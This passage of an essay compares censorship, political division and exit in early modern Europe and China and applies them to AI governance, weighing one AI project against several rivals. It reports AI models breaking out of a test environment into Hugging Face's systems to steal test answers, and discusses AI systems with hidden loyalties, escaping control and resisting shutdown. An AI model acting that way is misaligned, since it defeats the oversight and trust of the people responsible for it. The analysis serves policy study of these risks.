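Catholic Europe is a better test of the effect of borders, because different authorities issued different lists of forbidden books at different times. Becker and colleagues matched 2,118 banned authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions. For each list, they compared how often banned and permitted authors were printed in cities within 500 kilometres, over the three decades before and after it. Before the University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544, an author on it had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The list reduced that chance by 1.5 percentage points,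 or about two-thirds.

The bans also reduced printing abroad, but generally by less than at home. The Paris list reduced the chance of a banned author being printed by 2.1 percentage points inside France and 1.3 points in nearby foreign cities. The Munich list of 1582 reduced it by 1.2 points in Bavaria and 0.2 points outside, but the Roman list of 1559 had small effects on both sides of the border. Some of the decline abroad probably came from other governments' bans, since Louvain, in the Netherlands, issued its own list two years after Paris. Older histories report that the Paris book trade moved to Lyon and other French towns, where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules, and that printing increased in Holland. The Roman list had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestant authors, who by then could publish in Protestant states, but it did reduce the printing of other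 banned authors.

These figures may overstate the censors' success. Printers of forbidden books sometimes gave a false city on the title page or none at all, and secret editions were less likely to survive and appear in a modern catalogue. The economists also had to treat everything a listed author wrote as banned, although about a third of the authors had only particular works on the lists.

People seem to have moved as well as books. Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022), in *The unintended consequences of censorship*, report that German cities that kept printing forbidden authors attracted more notable people, judging by where those people were born and died. The theory of exit predicts this, though a city rich and confident enough to defy the Church may have attracted them anyway.

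The cost to a country that could not escape its censors shows up in Italy. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, collected scholars from universities and academies and counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. These are the medians for scholars with at least one publication:

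| | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| Germany and Austria | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| All Europe | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to estimate how much of Italy's decline was due to censorship. In it, each generation of authors draws ideas from the books the last one left behind. Books are either conformist or revolutionary, and printers choose which kind to produce. Banning a revolutionary book leaves the next generation fewer revolutionary ideas to draw on, which makes such books less attractive to produce, so the effect grows. In the model, censoring 18 percent of revolutionary books reduced the share of revolutionary authors from 52 percent to 29 percent over about two centuries, and half the damage came from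 talented people choosing safer subjects.

They conclude that the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher without censorship. Taken literally, this means that a scholar with 27 publications would have had about 110, an enormous increase that would put Italy between Germany and Britain. I trust the direction of this result more than its size, because the figure depends on the model being right about how ideas pass between generations. Italy also suffered plague, war and the loss of trade to the Atlantic ports, but the only other cause they compare with censorship is the fall in income, which accounts for about a quarter as much.

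Italy's division into several states did little to protect its scholars, because the same Church operated in all of them and Spain ruled Milan and Naples. A dissenter's safety depends on how many authorities decide separately, and that number can be much smaller than the number of states. The European median hardly changed while Italy's collapsed, so division protected learning in Europe as a whole far better than it protected learning in Italy.

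### Who can contradict an AI company?

AI researchers have also left one company and continued their work at a rival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who had helped run safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence the same year. A rival company gave these people an income, the tools for their work and an audience that their former employer did not control, much as Rotterdam did for Bayle.

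People who left an AI company were not always free to speak. In 2024, The Hill reported, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Six of them signed anonymously. OpenAI had just promised not to enforce contract terms under which former employees who criticised it could lose their shares. In 2025 California passed a law that bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers. The law protects people who report to the authorities, but most of what they would report is still secret.

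Outsiders can expose problems too, if they have the skill and some reason to look. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and told the police, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Independent experts then argued publicly that the models might have crossed the danger level at which OpenAI had promised to pause development.

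Later that month, employees of several companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research in case that became necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 names, including 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

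Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, so it was not a revolt. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names from a letter their own bosses had endorsed, which suggests how few would sign one their bosses opposed. The letter carried weight because of the number of companies involved. The head of one watchdog group told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals is a warning worth attention. If all the signatories had worked for one employer, readers would have found it harder to tell a shared judgment from company policy.

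### What would survive inside one secret project?

The Manhattan Project gives some idea of how a single organization can suppress dissent. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the terms of surrender public. The petition went through the project's chain of command, Truman never saw it, and the government kept it classified for years.

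A secret AI project would have the same powers. It could forbid people to take their knowledge elsewhere, and there would be no comparable employer nearby. Fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to recognise a problem. Forethought is particularly worried about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems trained to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. These would be easier to install unnoticed in a single project, because fewer independent experts could examine the systems.

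Secrecy alone causes much of this damage. Staff at five classified projects would not produce a joint letter either if they could not talk to one another. A single project that published its safety results and let its staff speak might tolerate more dissent than several secretive companies do. But a project built to stay ahead of China would probably be secret.

The simplest substitute for exit is a protected right to object. Imperial China had one, since its officials had a recognised duty to tell the emperor when he was wrong. In 1566 the official Hai Rui accused the Jiajing emperor of neglecting the government, reportedly after buying his own coffin. The emperor imprisoned him, and he was released only because the emperor died. A right to object is useful only to the extent that objectors are protected from the person they criticise, so in an AI project they must be able to go to somebody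 the director cannot dismiss.

Inspectors would be a stronger safeguard, provided that someone outside the project chose them, paid them and granted their security clearances. They would need to see the training process as well as the finished model, because a secret loyalty might not show up in ordinary use. In an international project, member states could appoint inspectors and hold vetoes over the most dangerous steps. But a veto helps only if the state knows what it is voting on, and it wouldn't help a researcher whose own government wants the project to go ahead, unless another member state offers that person a job.

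Forethought points out a weakness in all such rules. Competing companies restrain one another whether or not anyone wants them to, while a single project's safeguards are policies that its leaders could later withdraw. A member state that could leave and take essential chip factories with it would be harder to ignore than an inspector. But that would only let governments leave, and the scientists would still have nowhere else to go.

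### When the heretic is reckless

Being able to leave protects people whether or not they are right. If a government stopped a company from training a dangerous system, the company's researchers could move to a country that allowed it, just as Paris printers' business moved to Lyon. An international ban would work by leaving them nowhere to go, the same lack of refuge that led to Servetus's execution.

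Well-meant departures can have a similar effect. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about safety, but they also gave OpenAI one of its strongest competitors. Whether this has made AI safer is disputed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, and that none of them can begin one alone without losing ground to rivals who are free to continue. The letter's signatories were in effect asking governments to limit their own employers' freedom of exit.

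A rule could treat building frontier AI differently from speaking about it. A sixteenth-century printer could move his type by cart, and the same press could print both heresy and complaints about the censor, so restricting presses also restricted criticism. A frontier developer needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to move or hide. Governments could therefore agree to restrict the largest training runs everywhere while leaving researchers free to resign, change employers and publish criticism. However, some warnings have to explain how to do the dangerous thing. Whoever decides which explanations are too dangerous to publish will have a censor's power and the same temptation to use it against critics.

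## Which was more dangerous, Europe's frequent wars or China's rare collapses?

Bayle could take refuge in Rotterdam because Europe was divided, but nine years before he arrived, Louis XIV had invaded the Dutch Republic and nearly conquered it. Unification spared China most wars of this kind, but when the empire collapsed, people across much of the country suffered at once.

Ko and colleagues compare these two dangers with the model of outside threats they use to explain China's unity. In the model, an empire without outside enemies needs no army, while two states that share a continent arm against each other even if nobody else threatens them. This is wasteful, because both would gain from equal cuts to their armies, but the extra soldiers become useful when an invader arrives. An empire defends only as many people as it must to avoid a revolution. If it can leave a fifth of the population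 exposed without causing one, it protects only four-fifths. Rival states already have larger armies than defence against outsiders requires, so they usually protect more of the continent.

In the model, the empire can also placate the people it leaves undefended by taxing them less, so low taxes accompany thin defences. Families keep more of their income and have more children, so the population grows faster in peacetime, but it also falls further during an invasion.

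### What rivalry cost

Tax records fit the first half of this account. These are the figures that Ko and colleagues compiled for 1750:

| | Tax per person (grams of silver) | Total revenue (tons of silver) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 189.4 | 368 |
| England | 109.1 | 821 |
| France | 48.7 | 1,081 |
| Spain | 46.2 | 439 |
| Average of nine European states | 58.0 | 403 |
| China | 11.8 | 2,633 |

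China's government collected more silver in taxes than the English, French and Dutch governments combined, but its taxes per person were about a fifth of the European average. Silver may have bought more in China, so Ko and colleagues also compared taxes with the cost of bare survival. Taxes came to 27 percent of that cost in Europe and 6 percent in China.

The European average appears to give every state equal weight, so the small, heavily taxed Dutch Republic pulls it up. Without the Dutch it would be about 42 grams. The figures also leave out some of what people paid, such as tithes and feudal dues in Europe and the unofficial fees that Chinese officials charged. These problems make the exact ratio doubtful, but even France took four times as much per person as China.

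European governments spent most of this money on war. Koyama estimates that around 1700 the Qing had 800,000 soldiers for 150 million people, or about 0.5 percent of the population. France had half as many soldiers but less than a seventh of the population. Sweden had 8.5 percent of its population under arms in 1707, and its military power collapsed later in the century.

### Counting the dead

The evidence on collapses is much weaker. Ko and colleagues count two wars in Europe before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, and five in China. The Chinese wars include the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, the Mongol invasions and the Manchu conquest, each of which destroyed an empire or nearly did. Most victims of such wars died of disease and hunger, not in battle.

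Counting only wars that killed at least five million people biases the comparison in Europe's favour. The count would leave out five wars that killed a million people each but include one that killed five million, even though the total deaths are the same. China also usually had more people, so a war there could reach five million deaths while killing a smaller share of the population.

Ko and colleagues call the death tolls "highly speculative" and rely only on their rough size. The figures come from a popular compendium by Matthew White. Book and Sword's *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology* attacks his methods. White's figure of 17 million deaths for the conqueror Tamerlane is the median of several published totals. None of those publications explained how anyone knew the total, so the median is also a guess.

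The An Lushan rebellion probably killed fewer than the 36 million people some writers claim, which would have been about a sixth of everyone on Earth. That figure is the drop in the number of people Tang officials registered, from about 53 million in 755 to about 17 million in 764. The China Project's *The end of China's golden age* notes that scholars have challenged those records. Many of the missing people were probably alive but uncounted, as after the fall of the Han.

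Estimates of the population loss during the Mongol conquest have similar problems. Ko and colleagues quote the historian Dieter Kuhn, who wrote that China's population fell by 30 million, or a third, to 75 million between 1223 and 1292. Those figures imply a starting population of 105 million, and so a loss of 29 percent. The outline *China under Mongol Rule* gives a larger fall, from 120 million in 1200 to 70 million in 1290, or 42 percent, but lists an incomplete census as a possible explanation. Mongol nobles held many northern households as private dependants, and officials may never have registered them.

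Plague may have caused some of the real losses. Cities that the Mongols besieged often suffered epidemics just after the siege ended. The China Project's *A Mongol siege, the Black Death, and the end of two dynasties* describes the historian Robert Hymes's hypothesis that the army's supplies carried infected rodents and fleas into China.

A more basic objection to using the Mongol conquest as evidence against unity is that China was divided at the time, with the Jin dynasty ruling the north and the Song ruling the south. The Mongols took 23 years to conquer the Jin, with help from Song troops at the end, and another 45 to conquer the Song. The An Lushan rebellion and the fall of the Ming in 1644 are better examples, because both began in a unified empire.

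Ko and colleagues also compare population growth in China and Europe over two thousand years. They see no clear difference in volatility before 400, when empires ruled both regions, or between 400 and 600, when both were divided. China's growth became more volatile than Europe's only after 600. The timing fits their theory well, but the figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had almost no data for many of their early numbers.

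*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) shows that McEvedy and Jones often assumed steady growth. Their England, for example, gains exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century. This method produces smooth figures whatever really happened. Chinese registers, by contrast, exaggerate collapses. Official counts fell as low as 7 million in the third century, while the historian Cao Shuji estimates 23 million. Ko and colleagues use Cao's more careful figures as a second source for China, but they have no equivalent for Europe. Part of the contrast between China and Europe may therefore come from differences in record-keeping.

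China undoubtedly suffered several enormous collapses, but estimates of its population losses are uncertain by tens of millions of people. The difference between China's losses and Europe's is uncertain by a similar amount.

### Why one bad century matters

Suppose a unified region grows by 50 percent in each of three centuries and loses a third of its population in the fourth. Its growth averages 29 percent a century. A divided region that pays for constant wars grows by only 25 percent, but does so every century. The unified region has the higher average and still ends up smaller:

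$$1.5 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2.25$$

$$1.25 \times 1.25 \times 1.25 \times 1.25 \approx 2.44$$

This happens because growth compounds. A one-third loss removes a third of everything earlier centuries added, and the region must then grow 50 percent to return to its previous level.

These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes reverse the result. If the unified region loses a quarter of its population in the bad century instead of a third, its population grows by a factor of 2.53 and ends up ahead of the divided region's. If a one-third loss comes once in eight centuries instead of once in four, the unified region's population grows by a factor of 11.4 and the divided region's by only 6. Rare collapses do more harm than steady waste only if they are deep or frequent enough, and the Chinese data are too poor to show whether China's were.

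Lost knowledge could make a collapse worse than the population figures alone indicate. Ko and colleagues cite research by Shekhar Aiyar and others on societies that kept most technical knowledge in people's heads. Such knowledge builds up slowly as a population grows, but it can disappear quickly when skilled people die before training anyone. Ko and colleagues conjecture that repeated interruptions like this help to explain why China, which led the world in technology before the Mongol conquests, did not industrialise first. The conjecture is reasonable, but they do not test it.

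In the most extreme case, a century multiplies the total by zero, and earlier growth makes no difference. Neither China nor Europe ever came near that, but some people fear that AI could cause it.

### The case for the large state

Rosenthal and Wong argue that China's unity was good for its economy, and they think historians have underestimated the harm that Europe's wars did. In *Why Did China Fall Behind Europe?*, published by History News Network, Wong writes that for much of its history Europe "was poor because it was at war". He concludes that Europe succeeded "despite rather than because of political competition".

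In a review of *Before and Beyond Divergence*, the economic historian Debin Ma (2012) finds Rosenthal and Wong's argument stimulating but poorly supported. He writes that the book relies heavily on war but has no comparative data on how often wars happened, how long they lasted or what they cost. It also has too little on Chinese rebellions, some of which may have destroyed more lives and property than any elsewhere. Ma accepts that Qing taxes were low. Rosenthal and Wong attribute this to the emperors' benevolence, but many scholars attribute it to a weak state that couldn't control its own tax collectors. That weakness would also help explain why the empire struggled with large rebellions.

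The historian Ian Morris (2012) defends large states by looking at a much longer period. In *The Evolution of War*, he argues that conquest created larger societies, whose rulers then stopped their subjects from killing one another. He estimates that 10 to 20 percent of people died violently in Stone Age societies, compared with 2 to 5 percent in the Roman, Han and Mauryan empires. His estimate rises to 5 to 10 percent across Eurasia's main farming belt from 200 to 1400, when many empires broke up, and falls to 1 to 2 percent worldwide in the twentieth century, despite two world wars.

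Morris calls his figures for the ancient empires a guess, and there are no proper statistics for the centuries that followed either. Scholars dispute the Stone Age rate, although Reason's *Blood and Leviathan*, a review of the book in which Morris developed the argument, says the evidence supports him. His rates measure violence, so they may leave out deaths from hunger and disease, which killed most of the victims when an empire fell.

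Even if the figures are right, they are clearer evidence that strong states reduce violence than that unity does. Morris himself estimates that by 1913 barely 1 percent of people in Western Europe could expect to die violently, although the region was still divided among many governments. France and Britain were large enough to keep the peace at home without ruling each other. But in 1914 they went to war with Germany. Morris attributes more than 100 million deaths to Germany's two attempts to unite Europe by force and Japan's similar effort in the Pacific.

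The kind of division may matter too. Reason's *Good Riddance to the Roman Empire*, a review of Scheidel's book, argues that division could make Europe rich only once its states had stable borders, stable governments and settled ways of dealing with one another, which they did not fully have until around 1650. This would explain why Europe was divided for a thousand years before it grew rich. During most of that time, its people suffered the harms of rivalry without the main economic benefit.

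Europe's wars probably did more harm in an ordinary century, but China's collapses were probably worse for those who lived through them. Nobody has good enough data to compare the total harm, even counting only people within the two regions.

### What Europe did to everyone else

Morris directly links European states' inability to conquer one another to their conquests overseas. Constant competition improved Europe's guns and its governments' ability to raise armies, and Europeans took both by ship to places that had no equivalent defence. He estimates that European empires and emigrants eventually took over at least half of the world's land and people.

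The death toll in the Americas is even harder to estimate than China's, partly because nobody knows how many people lived there before Europeans arrived. Guinnane reports that twentieth-century estimates for the area north of Mexico City first ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and that later research narrowed the range only to between 1.2 million and 6.1 million. Imported diseases caused many of the deaths, and conquest, forced labour and displacement made the diseases deadlier. The Atlantic slave trade is better documented, and historians of its voyages estimate that ships took about 12.5 million enslaved people from Africa and that nearly two million of them died at sea.

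Rivalry also made the slave trade harder to stop. In 1807 Britain banned its own ships from taking part, but other countries' ships continued. The British navy then spent decades intercepting them, which it could do only because no other navy was as strong. A single European authority could have ended the trade sooner or protected it for longer.

Unified empires also conquered outsiders, so division was not the only cause of such conquests. In the 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, a nomadic people of Central Asia, through massacre, while smallpox killed many others. But weighing the benefits of European competition against European deaths alone leaves out millions of its victims. Similarly, most countries build no frontier AI but would still suffer from a war or an accident caused by the developers' rivalry.

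### Which failures leave survivors?

The argument that division is safer depends on failures staying local. When a European state failed, it damaged part of the continent, and others survived to rebuild. The Thirty Years War of 1618–48 killed a large share of the people in parts of Germany, but Switzerland mostly stayed out of it, and Swiss settlers later moved into the emptied villages of the Palatinate, on the Rhine.

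Division can make a region-wide collapse less likely even if each state is as likely to fail as a single empire. Suppose an empire has a 10 percent chance each century of losing a third of its people. Ten equal states that each face the same chance lose just as many people on average. But in a typical century one of the ten collapses, the region loses about 3 percent of its population, and nine states remain to send food, settlers and books. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten collapse in the same century is one in ten billion.

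The Black Death struck Europe's states together rather than independently. It reached most of the continent between 1347 and 1351 and killed perhaps a third to a half of its people, the only continent-wide population collapse that Ko and colleagues find there after the fall of Rome. Having many governments did not stop it, though it helped somewhat with later outbreaks. In 1377 the city-state of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from infected places, and other ports eventually did the same. Europe could benefit from Ragusa's experiment only because enough people had survived the first outbreak.

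Wars between rivals used to be frequent and survivable, but rivalry between nuclear powers can cause a collapse larger than any in Chinese history. Morris estimates that in the 1980s a Soviet–American exchange aimed at each side's nuclear forces would have killed about 300 million people on the first day, and that attacks on cities would have killed more than a billion within weeks.

AI failures differ in the same way. Some would damage one developer and its customers, while others would reach everyone:

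| Failure | Does the damage stay with one developer? | Who could repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty product | Usually, unless competitors' products have the same fault | Customers can switch to another developer |
| Breached company | Often, but not if thieves copy a dangerous model | Other companies keep working, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Any country that still has working laboratories and hospitals |
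| Loss of control over AI | Perhaps, if the system is weak | Possibly nobody, if it is strong |

A faulty product is the closest AI equivalent of a failed European state. If one company's model gives dangerous medical advice, hospitals can switch to another. But if unified control leaves every hospital dependent on a single project's model, the same mistake can harm patients everywhere before anyone has an alternative to compare it with.

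Having several developers is safer in this respect only if their products differ. Companies that train on the same data, or distil one another's models, may reproduce the same fault. Companies that rent computers from the same supplier may all stop working on the same day.

A breach is harder to classify because the harm depends on what the intruders take. Stealing customer records does serious but limited harm. But if intruders steal a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot get the stolen weights back.

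Dividing control of AI would do almost nothing to contain an engineered pandemic, since infected people would carry it across borders whichever company's AI had helped to design it. Having several countries could still help with the response. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world developed vaccines separately, so the world still had others when Merck abandoned both of its main candidates in January 2021. That is a reason to have many vaccine makers and independent health authorities, but not to have many companies whose models can help someone design a pathogen.

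Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A weak system might do only local damage, like the OpenAI models that Hugging Face contained in July. A much more capable system might copy itself to computers in many countries and resist every attempt to shut it down. Another developer could then act as the surviving neighbour only if its own AI were strong enough to help and free of the same fault. If the escaped system had a decisive lead, there might be no such neighbour.

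Having several developers does little to limit the damage from a failure that reaches everyone. It matters mainly because it could make such a failure more or less likely.

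## Would one AI project be safer than several?

Merging the developers would leave fewer organisations to race one another or make a fatal mistake, but it would also leave no other developer close enough to catch the merged project's mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers how merging US AI companies, or shutting down all but the leader, would affect racing and security. Forethought calls the essay a rough research note, but few others compare the two arrangements directly.

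### Rivalry at home and with China

A single American project would have no American competitor to race. Forethought thinks this would help less than it seems to, partly because teams inside the project might still race one another. Competition also does some good, because companies look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products where customers can tell the difference. Regulation could slow separate companies without merging them, so the fair comparison is between a merged project and well-regulated companies. Regulation might not work well, but a government that couldn't regulate five companies might not run one project well either.

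The effect of a single project on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead can stop and test its systems at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken, so speeding up early could let it slow down later. Pooling computers would lengthen the lead, by about 14 months in the earlier example of five equal companies.

Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. China could merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. Bureaucracy might slow the American project, or China might try to slow it by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Even if the lead did grow, the project might not use it to pause, because a pause would be politically hard to justify for a project created to beat China. On balance, Forethought expects a merger to intensify the race with China, though it admits that China,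 which has about a seventh of America's computing power, may have too few chips to respond.

### Would one project be harder to rob?

Theft also affects the race, because an American lead is worth little if China can steal the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Some weaknesses, such as the number of employees who could leak secrets, grow with an organisation's size, so a very large project could have more of them than several small ones.

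Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a single project on theft is unclear. Criminals and small states would probably find one well-guarded project too difficult to steal from, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to. The government could also protect several companies by requiring them to meet high security standards at their own expense.

Critics of the essay replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. If each of five companies had an independent 10 percent chance each year of having its best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. Merging would make theft more likely only if the merged project attracted enough extra attacks to raise its own risk from 10 percent to above 41 percent. The five companies' models are close enough in ability that a thief would be content with any of them. This makes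 security a stronger argument for merging than Forethought allows, at least against thieves other than China.

### A tentative verdict

Forethought tentatively opposes centralising, mainly because it could concentrate power. It thinks the number of projects matters less than whether either arrangement is done well or badly.

The most damaging criticism is that Forethought's conclusion depends on its estimate that the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 percent. Concentrated power is dangerous only if people still control the AI, so someone who thinks people will probably lose control should worry less about who is in charge and more about whether the first very powerful system is safe. Forethought accepts that higher estimates could reverse its conclusion and says it has not modelled the trade-off.

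Another critic objected to comparing the two arrangements at the same date. If merging speeds up AI development, the merged project in 2030 would be more capable than the separate companies would have been, and more dangerous for that reason alone. It is fairer to compare how much safety work each would have done by the time it reached the same capability.

Others doubted that a merger would speed up AI at all. They pointed to nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s before funding concentrated on one expensive design and progress slowed. Sceptics of this comparison replied that the difficulty of fusion may have caused the centralisation rather than resulted from it. Another worry was that a president might appoint someone careless to run the project, and the other four companies could no longer compensate.

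### Counting the chances of disaster

Some critics compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn. Most balls may be harmless, but one bad ball is enough, so more projects mean more danger. If five independent projects each have a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 \approx 0.226$$

or 22.6 percent. This is the formula that gave ten independent rulers a good chance of backing a voyage like Columbus's, applied to a disaster instead of a discovery.

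The result depends heavily on whether the projects' risks are independent. If all five developers use a training method with the same hidden flaw, either all of them fail or none does, so the total risk is still 5 percent. If half of each project's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 14 percent.

A single project might be more or less dangerous than each of the five, because it would be under less pressure to hurry but would also receive less outside criticism. If the five projects are independent and each carries a 5 percent risk, their combined risk is 22.6 percent. A single project would be safer than the five together as long as its own risk was below that level, which is more than four times the risk of any one of them.

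Rivals could change this by containing one another's failures. The table gives the total risk from five independent projects. The last column assumes that racing has doubled the risk from each:

| Chance that rivals contain a failure | Each project's risk is 5% | Each project's risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 22.6% |
| 80% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

A single project is safer than several if its risk is below the figure in the table. Five careful projects would be as safe as one equally careful project only if rivals contained about 80% of failures.

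That would be hard, particularly with failures that spread across the world, but not impossible. If each of five projects independently had an even chance of producing a trustworthy AI, there would be a 97 percent chance of at least one trustworthy system and the same chance of at least one untrustworthy one. People could use a trustworthy system against a dangerous one, so which of these matters more depends on whether attack or defence is easier.

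Shared flaws remove the extra risk of having several projects, but they also make containment less likely.

The urn comparison also counts each project as a single draw, but the danger comes from the systems a project builds. A monopoly that trained five generations of increasingly powerful AI would also be drawing five times.

### Do rival models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different companies' models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing at random among them would have agreed a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

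In the first set, being made by the same company raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong answer, even when different companies had made them. The questions may explain some of this. If an official answer is wrong, for example, two excellent models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake.

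Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those rejections were deserved because the applicants were weak, but the result still illustrates how little protection 20 separate decisions may give when the models rate applicants similarly.

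*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure of similarity, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. The paper also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. When AI models graded other models' answers, they favoured models similar to themselves. These findings weaken the case for having one company's AI supervise another's.

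Software engineers faced the same problem before AI. They hoped that several programs written separately from one specification would rarely fail together, making a majority vote very reliable. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the best-known test, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran in 1986. In that test, 24 of the programs had faults, and they failed on the same inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes similar results for AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs from 23 models and again found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

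*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) similarly finds that in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies behave more alike than two weak models from the same company.

The evidence that different models give similar creative answers is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar in meaning models' answers to open-ended requests were. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. It is hard to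 know how unusual the remaining similarity is without a comparison group of people answering the same requests.

None of these studies measured whether two developers' AI systems would both turn against people, which nobody could test safely. But they make it hard to defend the assumption that such failures are fully independent. If each of five projects had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is probably well below the 22.6 percent that independence implies. However, if models keep growing more alike as they improve, rivals will become less able to correct one another's mistakes as those mistakes become more dangerous.

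### How racing changes the risk

So far each project's risk has been a fixed number, but rivalry can change it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, created a simple model of how this happens:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
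3. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. Against this, it runs an extra risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

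$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that is unlikely to win has little to lose by being reckless. With an enmity of 1 and *μ* at 2, the chances of disaster are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

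Knowledge of other teams' progress is dangerous because it reveals close races. If everyone can see that the second team is just behind, the leader has to cut safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to cut further than the leader has. At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

Adding teams doesn't always raise the chance of disaster. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When *μ* is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

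The model's assumptions guarantee that a monopoly is safe, so its results are not evidence that one would be. In the model, any team can make itself completely safe by working more slowly, and a team with no rivals has no reason not to. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster and that teams choose their safety level once, without being able to respond to one another or make agreements.

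### What newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) revised these assumptions. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifted spending towards speed and raised the risk of catastrophe. With enough competitors, firms raced even when they expected reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would ruin them whether or not they took part.

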